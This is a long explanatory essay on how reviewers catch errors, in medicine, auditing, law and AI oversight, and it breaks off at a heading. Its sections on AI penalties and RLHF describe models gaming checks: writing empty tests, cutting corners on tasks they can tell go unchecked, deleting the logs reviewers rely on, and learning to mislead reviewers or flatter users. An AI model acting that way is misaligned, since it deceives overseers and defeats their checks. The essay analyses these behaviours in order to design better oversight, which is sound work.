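Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. More of the difference may appear in later rounds. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

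Detection rose for most types of cancer, but AI-supported screening may be worse at finding invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. It found 31 of them, while double reading found 40. That difference could easily be due to chance. A programme that used the system for years could test this by sending a random share of the low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist.

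### Routing by stated confidence

Many AI systems can report how confident they are in an answer, so reviewers can save time by checking only the doubtful cases, as Ahmadia and colleagues recommend for document review. This is a form of escalation, and like relying on paralegals to ask questions, it misses confident mistakes.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To help a reviewer decide which answers to check, its confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the reviewer no way to choose among them.

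GPT-4o was poorly calibrated when it labelled headlines about global warming for Candès and colleagues. Their figures imply that about 16% of the labels it gave an uncertainty below 10% were wrong, if the experts who labelled the rest of the headlines made no mistakes. A newer model may be better calibrated, but a reviewer would have to test it on the task being reviewed to know.

Training can make the problem worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers a model's score. If a wrong answer loses a point, abstaining scores better on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. Developers who want a system to escalate doubtful cases therefore need to give it some credit for escalating, but too much credit would lead it to escalate everything.

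Scores can also shift when a system moves to new data. The makers of Transpara had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group, but only 7.2% of those in the Swedish trial received a 10. The trial still had good results, but a hospital that had hired enough radiologists to double-read a tenth of its examinations would have double-read fewer than planned. Continuous random checks, like those in Zhang and colleagues' method for labelling cells, are one way to deal with such shifts.

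A model's low confidence also doesn't show that a person would do better. Methods called "learning to defer" use past cases to predict how well both the model and the reviewer will do. Suppose a model reads faded handwriting correctly 70% of the time and its reviewer 60%, while on typed drug doses the model gets 97% right and the reviewer 99.5%. A rule based on the model's confidence would send the handwriting to the reviewer and make the results worse. A system that had learned to defer would send the drug doses instead, and the reviewer would prevent five of every six errors.

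Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On cases like these, sending the model's doubtful answers to a doctor might have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The result does not mean that hospitals should remove the doctors, because written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic.

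To learn when to defer, a system needs cases with known correct answers that the model and the reviewer have answered separately. If the training data includes only cases that past reviewers chose to check, the system will learn little about the rest. Some cases should therefore be chosen at random, and the developer needs new cases whenever the model changes.

### Checks that discourage cutting corners

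Random checks also give people a reason to do every item properly, including the ones that end up unchecked, because any item might be checked. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which a worker decides whether to cut corners and a reviewer decides whether to check the work.

Say that cutting a corner saves the worker 1 unit of effort, being caught costs 20, and a reviewer who checks a faulty item has a 50% chance of finding the fault. If the reviewer checks 10% of items, the worker's chance of being caught is 5%. The expected penalty is 5% of 20, which is 1, so the worker gains nothing on average. In general, the share to check is

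gain ÷ (catch rate × penalty).

If the catch rate falls to 25%, the reviewer must check 20% of items to deter as much. If the penalty also falls to 5, the reviewer must check 80%. A firm that rarely punishes anyone therefore gets little deterrence from its checks, even if it samples items fairly.

The reviewer has incentives too. Suppose each check costs the firm 1 and prevents an average loss of 20 when the item is faulty. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of items are faulty. If the worker stops cutting corners, the firm will be tempted to stop checking, and then the worker can start again. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the worker cuts corners on 5% of items and the firm checks 10%. Doubling the penalty for being caught lets the firm halve its checks, but the worker still cuts corners on 5% of items.

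The firm can do better by committing to check 11% of items even if it never finds anything wrong. The worker then loses on average by cutting a corner. This is an argument for fixed minimums like the one for cervical smears, which a laboratory can't drop after a good year. (That rule and this example both use 10%, but only by coincidence.)

Targeted checks deter people from cutting corners only on work that the reviewer might check. If paralegals know that the partner reads every letter about a claim over £50,000 and no others, they have no reason to fear a check on a £5,000 claim. The partner can still check large claims more often, as long as every letter has some chance of selection. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The paralegals with the outdated template thought they were doing the job properly, so the threat of a fine, however large, would not have led them to read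 the lease.

### What a penalty means for an AI system

An AI system has no salary or career to lose, but in reinforcement learning a lower score can serve as the 20-unit penalty. Suppose a system gains 1 point by skipping a test of its code, loses 20 if a reviewer finds out, and faces the same 10% check rate and 50% catch rate. Over many attempts, skipping the test earns it nothing on average. With slightly more checking, training should push it towards running the tests. The system doesn't need to fear the penalty or even know about it, because training adjusts its behaviour after the fact.

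But the 50% catch rate is an average. If reviewers always notice a missing test but never notice a test that checks nothing, the system loses points for leaving tests out and gains them for writing empty ones, so training favours empty tests. A human worker might discover this too, but an AI system tries so many variations during training that it is more likely to find whatever reviewers overlook.

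After training, a bad review changes a system's behaviour only if someone acts on it. The developer could retrain the system, or a customer could restrict what it may do. The prospect of retraining or restriction would influence the system in advance only if it considers them when it acts, and a supervisor shouldn't assume that it does. The developer may respond more to the threat of losing customers than the system does, and it can improve the system or add its own checks.

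Deterrence also requires that the system cannot tell which work someone will check. Suppose an AI system does 1,000 tasks and a firm checks 100 of them, but the system can tell that 450 of the others are safe from checks, perhaps because the firm never samples work done overnight. The system could then cut corners on those 450 without risking a penalty. Each of the remaining 550 tasks has an 18% chance of being checked, which is more than enough to deter the system from cutting corners on them. If it does cut corners on the 450, the firm finds no faults in its 100 checks and concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of tasks are faulty, when 45% are.

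The firm can make such signals harder to find by waiting until the system has finished, choosing items at random from all its real work, and holding those items back until someone has reviewed them. It can also train a simple model to predict, from the tasks alone, which ones reviewers will check. If the model does much better than chance, the selection is not as random as the firm thinks, and the AI system may be able to spot the same pattern.

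Random checks are a poor deterrent if one act could bring a very large gain. If reviewers check 10% of actions and catch half of the violations they check, the penalty must be 20 times the gain to deter the act. There may be no penalty that large, especially if the act lets the system avoid the consequences, for example by deleting the logs that reviewers rely on. The firm needs to require approval before every action of this kind.

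## How often reviewers catch errors, and who checks them

Closer review is worthwhile only if it finds errors that lighter review would miss. Few organisations know whether theirs does, because they see the errors their reviewers catch but rarely learn about the ones they miss. The best evidence comes from trials that assigned closer supervision at random and from experiments in which researchers planted errors and counted how many the reviewers found.

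### Two trials of closer supervision

In 2018 Finn and colleagues published a randomised trial from the general medical service of a large American teaching hospital. Each of 22 attending physicians supervised residents in two ways, in random order. Under standard supervision, the attending saw new patients with the residents and discussed existing patients later in the day. Under closer supervision, the attending also joined the morning rounds on existing patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (2019). Becker's Hospital Review's *Closer supervision of resident physicians doesn't curb medical errors, study finds* reports that 188 residents took part.

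| | Standard | Closer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Minutes that interns (first-year residents) spoke on rounds | 64 | 55 |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| Senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days. The error rate was 15% lower under closer supervision, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). The confidence intervals for the two rates are consistent with either a reduction of about a third or an increase of about a tenth. Ciarkowski, summarising the trial for The Hospitalist, concludes that attendings' presence on rounds "does not improve patient safety", a stronger claim than the figures support.

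The effect on teaching is clearer. When the attending was there, interns spoke less and felt less able to make decisions, though the team spent as long discussing existing patients either way. Ciarkowski also points out that the trial took place at a single hospital whose programme emphasises residents' autonomy, so other hospitals might get different results. Since attendings saw every new patient under both arrangements, the trial mostly tested a second look at plans a senior doctor had already discussed.

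*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) tested whether patients do better when an intensivist, a specialist in intensive care, stays in the unit overnight. For a year, a Philadelphia hospital chose at random which weeks would have one. Among 1,598 patients, 19% of those admitted in weeks with a night intensivist died in the unit, compared with 18% of those admitted in other weeks. Both groups stayed about equally long. Outcomes were no better even for the sickest patients, for patients admitted at night, or for patients admitted when the residents were newest.

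In the other weeks, residents had to discuss every admission and critical event with an intensivist or a fellow (a doctor training in intensive care) within an hour, by phone if necessary. The intensivists at home received a median of two calls a night, and so did the fellows. The trial therefore compared a supervisor in the unit with a strict escalation rule, and the rule did about as well. Kerlin and colleagues add that any benefit from the on-site supervisor may have been limited to too few patients for the trial to detect, or handovers between day and night doctors may have cancelled it out.

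Most of the residents who answered a survey thought the night intensivists improved care, and the attendings in Finn's trial rated care higher when they had joined the rounds. The measured outcomes did not confirm these impressions in either trial.

*Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* also found no link between night staffing and deaths. But supervision can be too loose. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, a study of three hospitals in Taiwan, found more return visits within 72 hours when residents had worked alone for over two hours, but not when they had worked alone for between 30 minutes and two hours. Neither study assigned supervision at random, so differences between the patients could explain the results. Still, the evidence together suggests that the first layer of supervision matters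 more than an extra layer.

### What audit reviewers find and miss

Audit researchers can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors in working papers, the record of an audit's tests and conclusions, and asking auditors to review them. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises these experiments and reports that reviewers rarely caught more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified tasks.

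Who catches an error depends partly on what kind it is. Mechanical errors are wrong sums or miscopied numbers, and conceptual errors are misapplied tests or results that needed follow-up work nobody did. Ramsay (1994) found that audit managers caught more of the conceptual errors, while seniors, who rank below them, caught more of the mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank down, with staff auditors catching more mechanical errors than seniors but fewer conceptual ones. When they pooled the results of two auditors, a staff auditor and a senior did better than two seniors or two staff auditors.

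In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) tested whether audit reviewers of each rank should look only for the errors they are good at finding. Among the 35 managers and 39 seniors in the study, those who looked for one kind of error were less accurate than those who looked for everything. They also took longer (Bamber and Ramsay, 2001, *Research Summary 13*). Perhaps this is because a reviewer who skips the arithmetic also understands the account less well.

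Auditors catch far more errors when they know the client's industry. Gold and colleagues cite a 75% catch rate for industry specialists on errors common in their own industry. That figure comes from an experiment in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002), which found that auditors were not effective at detecting errors outside their specialism. The experiment also compared real teams with pairs whose senior and manager worked separately and had their findings pooled. Within their specialism, the separate pairs found more mechanical errors than the real teams, so working together lost some of the benefit of a second reviewer.

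Reviewers' own estimates of how well they catch errors are no substitute for measurement. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that both staff and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgments about errors. Overconfidence can also lead reviewers to check too few items. If a partner believes she catches 80% of errors but catches only 50%, she will check 373 items to rule out a 1% error rate when she needs to check 598.

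Catch rates in real audits could be higher or lower than in these experiments. Real reviewers can question the person who did the work, and they know the client. But errors are usually rarer in real work, and people searching for something rare tend to miss it more often.

A firm can cheaply plant errors in an AI system's work in the same way. The planted errors need to resemble the ones the system makes, because a reviewer who spots every planted spelling mistake may still miss a plausible but wrong reading of a contract.

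### Work written for the reviewer

Audit staff know who will read their papers and write them accordingly, which audit researchers call "stylisation". Rich, Solomon and Trotman (1997) described review as partly persuasion, in which preparers shape their papers to satisfy a particular reviewer. In *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, 2005), public-sector senior auditors and managers said they tailored both the presentation and the content of their papers to different reviewers. They were less aware that their own staff did the same for them.

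Much of this is harmless, such as putting the conclusion first for a manager who prefers it there. The danger is that the preparer will also play down whatever the manager would have questioned.

Reviewers can sometimes spot slanted work. Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, gave auditors a memo about whether a client's largest customer would pay its debts. Some memos set out the evidence neutrally and others emphasised whatever supported the preparer's conclusion. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, found more mixed results. Reviewers' expectations of the preparer could help or hinder them in finding errors, depending partly on how sensitive they were to stylisation.

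Knowing that a preparer is biased can even make a review worse. Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases* describes an experiment by Frank and Hoffman in which 119 audit managers reviewed a junior colleague's view on whether a company should write down its inventory. Some managers also learned how the colleague felt about the company's financial controller.

| Preparer's recommendation | What the reviewer knew | Reviewer's average write-down |
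|---|---|---|
| No write-down | Nothing about the preparer's feelings | $119,200 |
| No write-down | The preparer liked the controller | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million | Nothing about the preparer's feelings | $183,103 |
| $1.2 million | The preparer disliked the controller | $357,333 |

In both cases, reviewers who knew of the bias ended up closer to the biased recommendation. Frank and Hoffman suggest that trying to ignore a judgment keeps it in mind. Some reviewers may instead have treated the preparer's feelings as information about the controller, although the scenario was designed to discourage this. Either way, a notice that AI output "may contain errors" could be a weak safeguard, though this experiment did not test one.

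### When approval becomes the training goal

A preparer learns a reviewer's tastes over months. Developers deliberately teach AI systems what people like by training them on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers better or only more convincing. They used it to train two small models, both now obsolete, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After the models were trained this way, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, reviewers caught 35% of wrong answers, down from 59%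 before the training. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests reviewers tended to run.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard example of reviewers being misled by accident, but its experiment had a serious flaw. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The automated judge that scored its answers was not given the stories either, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead.

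Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran one version of the story task with the full text and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was again close to chance but no longer fell as the judge's scores rose, so the original result seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers.

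*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the story from the judge to imitate real reviewers, who also lack time to check a long document. This fairly describes much review, but the original paper should have explained it. The experiment provides little evidence about training in which the judge can check the answer, but better evidence about work that the model can't do and the judge can't check, where training can reward only persuasion.

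The critics accept that the incentive is real and say it has affected products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to this behavior.

Training on approval can also undermine a reviewer's most natural check, asking whether the worker is sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models treat this question as a sign that their first answer was wrong and may change it even when the reviewer is mistaken. This explanation is tentative because the study could not examine the models' internal workings. A reviewer can test for the problem by questioning some answers already known to be right. If the system changes those too, a changed answer is not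 evidence of an error.

### Approving without reading

Some reviewers catch no errors because they don't check the work. In June 2025 the Divisional Court in London heard two cases together, under the name Ayinde, in which lawyers had not looked up false citations. In one, a barrister's grounds for judicial review cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools.

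Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, also affects reviewers who do check the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in around 55% of scenarios where the automation was wrong, although they had the information to notice the problem. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

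A later trial suggests that training people to use AI does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who were already trained in AI, including how to assess its output. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice was sound. Every doctor had AI advice, so the trial can't show how they would have done without it.

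In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show whether users review the requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful. A user who approves 93% of them without reading will let through about nine of the ten. A careful user could refuse all ten, along with 60 others that seemed unnecessary, and have the same approval rate. To tell the two apart, someone would have to plant harmful requests in a safe test environment and see who refuses them.

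### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers who haven't done the work themselves for years may miss errors even when they read everything. A World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and stops noticing what the drafts leave out. The article offers no new data, and the evidence for its argument is still thin.

Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, looked at a similar change in auditing, where firms had moved basic tasks to service centres. In an experiment, accounting students who carried out audit tests before reviewing someone else's found more mechanical errors than students who only reviewed. Having a senior auditor in the room also helped, especially for those who had carried out tests first. This shows that practice helps beginners, but not that experts lose their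 skill without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28% of patients. After a few months with the system, that rate was 22% in patients they examined without it. If the drop was due to a loss of skill, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the patients with adenomas they would once have found. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

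As a remedy, the World Economic Forum article suggests that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. A law firm could have each reviewing solicitor draft one contract in ten from scratch and then compare it with the AI system's version. The firm would also learn from the comparison what its reviewers had been missing.

### Reviewing the reviewers

Audits of US listed companies must have a second review. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, an experienced auditor from outside the team, called the engagement quality reviewer, evaluates the team's significant judgments before the firm can release its report. The reviewer cannot have led either of the company's previous two audits. The reviewer talks to the engagement partner and reads selected documents but does not repeat the tests. This keeps the second review short but makes it depend on the team's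 own papers. If nobody on the team noticed a risk, the papers may contain little to alert the reviewer.

PCAOB inspectors check completed audits, which should already have passed review by both the partner and an engagement quality reviewer. In 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, they found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%.

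Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these percentages don't apply to audits as a whole. But inspectors also read only parts of each audit, so they will have missed some problems. A company's accounts can be right even if its auditor did too little to confirm them, so an inadequate audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The figures are strong evidence that two levels of internal review let many inadequate audits through, though we can't reliably estimate how many from them.

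Radiologists have built second-tier review into their daily work. A radiologist who reads a new scan usually compares it with the patient's previous one. Under RADPEER, an American College of Radiology programme, the radiologist also scores the colleague's earlier report, recording whether they agree and, if not, how easy the finding was to miss. Published results typically show disagreement in a few per cent of cases.

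Blind rereading can produce a much higher rate of disagreement. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) had experienced radiologists reread abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. The radiologists had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases. Some of the gap exists because these scans are harder to read than most, but reviewers who have seen a colleague's answer probably also find it easier to agree. The radiologists disagreed with their own earlier reports in 32% of cases, so many of the disagreements must reflect the difficulty of the scans rather than carelessness by the first reader.

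Errors also come to light by accident, when someone opens a file after the review is finished. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors what they would do if they found such an error. Auditors were more willing to report a colleague's error in an office that treated mistakes as something to learn from than in one that blamed people for them. The study found no such difference for auditors' own errors. A firm that punishes every mistake may therefore have more errors even though it records fewer.

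### Errors that both reviewers miss

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and miss them independently, the second will catch 80% of the 20% that the first missed. Together they catch 96%:

1 − (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.96.

Now suppose that 15% of errors are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because neither knows about a recent change in the law. Each still catches 80% of all errors, so out of every 100 errors, each catches 80 of the 85 visible ones. The first reviewer misses 20, of which 15 are invisible. The second catches nearly all of the other five, so the pair catches about 85%. The table shows how the combined catch rate depends on the share of errors that neither reviewer can see.

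| Errors invisible to every reviewer | One reviewer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| 5% | 80% | 93% | 95% |
| 15% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When 15% of errors are invisible to one kind of reviewer, a third reviewer of that kind adds almost nothing. A worse reviewer with different blind spots would be much more useful than a good one with the same blind spots. If the first reviewer catches 80% of errors, and the second catches only half but is as likely to catch the ones the first missed as any others, the pair catches 90%. Harding and Trotman's mixed pairs had this kind of advantage.

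Reviewers may also be less careful when they know someone else is checking the same work. If each one's catch rate drops from 80% to 55%, the two together catch about 80%, so the firm pays for a second review without catching more errors. Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 10% of sound documents, at least one of two independent reviewers will object to 19% of them.

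A firm can use the overlap between two reviewers to estimate how many errors there are, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch:

total errors ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

Suppose there are 1,000 errors, including 150 that neither of two reviewers can detect. Each reviewer finds 800, and about 753 of these are the same. The formula gives 800 × 800 ÷ 753, or about 850 errors, which leaves out the 150 that neither can detect. The firm would conclude that each reviewer catches 94% of errors, when the true figure is 80%. Comparing the two reviewers' findings can't show how many errors both are unable to detect. To find that out, the firm needs planted errors, a different kind of reviewer, or data on later outcomes, such as cancers that appear between screenings.

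### AI reviewing AI

Copies of one model are likely to share many blind spots. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents review 72 statistics projects by graduate students at the University of Michigan. All four ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different instructions. One had only the basic task, one had a checklist and course notes, one could write new guidance for itself as it went, and one challenged each of its own criticisms before including it.

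Other students had already reviewed the projects, and the course instructor had checked their comments. On average, each agent raised between 32% and 36% of the issues that people had raised. All four agents missed the same 271 issues. Judging by the paper's averages for each semester, people raised between 520 and 630 issues, so the share that all four missed was probably between 43% and 52%. If the agents had missed issues independently, that share would have been about 19%.

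Some of those issues may have been harder for any reviewer to spot, and the AI agents that matched the two sets of reviews made some mistakes. The reviewing agents could also make no more than 15 points per project. But changing the instructions mainly changed which problems an agent emphasised. A company that gives three copies of a model the roles of author, critic and auditor shouldn't count them as three independent reviewers.

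The agents also found serious problems that people had missed, such as code that ran without error but calculated the wrong quantity, and data loaded in reverse order. People were better at noticing misleading graphs and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. So a person and an AI agent together would probably have found more than two agents, for the same reason that a staff auditor and a senior found more than two seniors.

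Using models from different companies should help, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Part of the excess probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which might fool people too. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

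*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports a related problem. AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Both papers studied models that are now outdated, so the correlations may have changed. If the earlier trend has continued, better models will make fewer mistakes but be less useful for catching one another's mistakes.

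AI review can still be better than what it replaces. Anthropic found that its users approved 93% of requests, so it offered a mode in which a model, instead of the user, decides whether most of the agent's actions may go ahead. In tests on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the reviewing model missed 17%. That is a high rate for a system meant to prevent deleted files and leaked passwords, but a user who approves every request without reading it would miss every case.

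Before adding another copy of an AI reviewer, a firm can plant errors in a batch of work and have each of its current copies review it. If the second copy finds few of the errors that the first missed, a third is unlikely to help. The firm would do better to spend the money on a person who knows the subject, or on a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, such as running the code or looking up the citation.

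## How professionals rely on experts they cannot check directly

An auditor's opinion on a company's accounts covers its pension debts, which an actuary usually calculates with methods that few auditors have learned. A second auditor would add little, because neither could redo the calculation. Judges have the same problem with forensic scientists, as do family doctors with heart specialists. They all depend on checks that don't require the expert's skills.

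### An auditor and an actuary

The PCAOB defines a specialist as a person or firm with special skill or knowledge outside accounting and auditing. Its *AS 1105* covers specialists who work for the company, *AS 1210* covers outsiders whom the audit firm hires, and an appendix to *AS 1201* covers the audit firm's own employees. Auditors once had the same responsibilities towards a company's specialist as towards an outsider they had hired, but the two have differed for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2019) explains that this is because a company's specialist helps to produce the figures that the auditor's specialist helps to check.

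The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) gives the example of a manufacturer that hires an actuary to calculate its pension obligation, the value today of the pensions it has promised. The auditor thinks the risk of misstatement is high and needs the actuary's work to reach a conclusion. Suppose the actuary estimates the obligation at $360 million for 4,500 current and former employees, an average of $80,000 each.

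The auditor first looks into the actuary's qualifications, reputation and experience with this type of work. She also asks whether the company could influence his conclusions, perhaps because his firm sells it other services. In the PCAOB's example, he is experienced and has no other ties to the company, so she can examine his work less closely. She would need stronger evidence from the petroleum engineer in another example, who reports to the company's finance chief and whose pay depends largely on its earnings.

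The company set the actuary's task, so the auditor can't change it. She also can't judge his assumptions about life expectancy, so she brings in an actuary from her own firm. They record that she will test the data and her colleague will evaluate the life-expectancy assumptions and the method.

AS 1105 requires the auditor to test whether the data the company gave the actuary are accurate and complete. She compares a sample of entries on the employee list with personnel files. Then she picks people from the payroll, looks for them on the list, and finds that the company left out 300 people at one factory. If their pensions are average, the estimated obligation is $24 million too low, even if the actuary calculated it correctly. PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who tested the financial data but not the employee list, and others who did nothing with a specialist's report except put it in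 the audit file.

She can also check some of the assumptions. The actuary converts future pensions into today's money with a 5% discount rate. At that rate, $1 million due in 20 years counts as 1,000,000 ÷ 1.05²⁰, or about $377,000. At 4% it would count as $456,000, so a rate one percentage point too high would understate this debt by 17%. The auditor can compare the rate with the yields on high-quality corporate bonds and find out whether the actuary or the company's management chose it. She doesn't have to redo the actuary's work or decide whether it meets every technical standard in his field.

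Next she compares his answer with her other evidence. She starts with last year's obligation of $380 million, adds a year's interest ($19 million) and newly earned pensions ($12 million), subtracts the $21 million the plan paid out, and gets $390 million. The actuary's figure is $30 million lower. The missing employees explain $24 million of the difference, and the actuary attributes the rest to a new life-expectancy table, which her colleague can evaluate.

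The standards name warning signs that ordinarily call for more work, including findings that conflict with other evidence, errors in the data, a report that limits how the auditor may use it, doubts about the specialist's skill, and a conflict of interest. Here the auditor would ask the company to correct the list, have the actuary recalculate, and check whether other factories are missing.

The procedure is much weaker against a mistake the whole field shares. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2012 that 20-year forecasts of life expectancy in several rich countries had been too low by an average of three years. Two well-qualified, independent actuaries could both have used such a forecast.

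Most of these steps would also work for a pension estimate from an AI system. The auditor could test the same employee list and compare the estimate with last year's. The assumptions the system lists may not be the ones it used, but she could have it rerun the calculation with a different discount rate and check whether the answer changes by the right amount. The system could do this in minutes, whereas an actuary would charge for the extra work. The hospital manager can make fewer of these checks on the encryption code, because there is no payroll to compare it with and no figure from last year.

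### When accountants may not use an expert

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) has written a stricter rule for outside experts, which takes effect from 15 December 2026. IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) requires accountants to evaluate an expert's competence, objectivity and capabilities (the time and resources to apply their expertise). According to IESBA's *Technical Overview* (2025), accountants may not use the work if the expert fails any of these tests, or if they can't determine whether the expert passes.

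In an audit, the expert must also disclose in writing any financial interests that they or their immediate family have in the company. The rule doesn't cover experts who work for the audit client, so it wouldn't apply to the manufacturer's actuary. The IAASB (2026), which sets international auditing standards, has amended them to match the new ethics rules.

IESBA also warns that an accountant may feel pressure to defer to an expert because of the expert's apparent authority, or may hesitate to reject one who has already done most of the work. A new field may have no qualifications or professional bodies to consult, so IESBA suggests considering the expert's experience in a similar or established field.

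Professionals judge experts' competence partly by whether they can explain their inputs, assumptions and methods. IESBA's code sets similar expectations for technology. ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, writes in its *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI* that "relying on unclear or unexplained outputs is not acceptable." But a fluent explanation is weak evidence of competence, particularly from an AI system whose training rewarded it for sounding convincing.

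### What auditors do with the advice

These rules are mainly meant to stop auditors from trusting experts too readily, but auditors can also make poor use of good advice. For *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (2019), Griffith interviewed 28 auditors and 14 valuation specialists. Rather than fully accept the specialists' work, the auditors tended to make it conform to their own views. Griffith concludes that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight". The interviews took place before the current US rules came into force, so practice may have improved.

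Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, found that specialists' caveats improved auditors' judgments when the auditors thought the client less credible. Auditors who thought the client more credible needed the caveats most, but discounted them and judged a biased estimate to be more reasonable.

An AI system could make this worse. An auditor who wants a valuation specialist to remove a caveat has to persuade a colleague, who may refuse. With an AI system, the auditor can ask for a shorter version without the caveats and will probably get one.

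### Supervising someone more experienced

The SRA considers it manageable for a solicitor three years into practice to supervise a colleague with 20 years' experience if the roles are clear and the firm has suitable controls. The supervisor must have enough expertise to understand the work and must be able, in practice, to direct and control it with confidence.

The solicitor therefore needs to understand her colleague's work but need not be better at it than he is. She could ask him to explain why he chose one court procedure over another, look up the deadline herself, and take anything unusual to a senior lawyer. The SRA suggests peer review by senior staff for novel or complex matters.

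If a law firm completely outsources work outside its expertise, for example to lawyers in another country, it doesn't have to supervise that work in the SRA's sense. Its contract with the client may still require it to take reasonable steps to make sure that the foreign lawyers supervise the work properly. A firm can't hand work to an AI system on the same terms, because the SRA requires an authorised individual to keep ultimate responsibility for the work.

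### Expert witnesses in court

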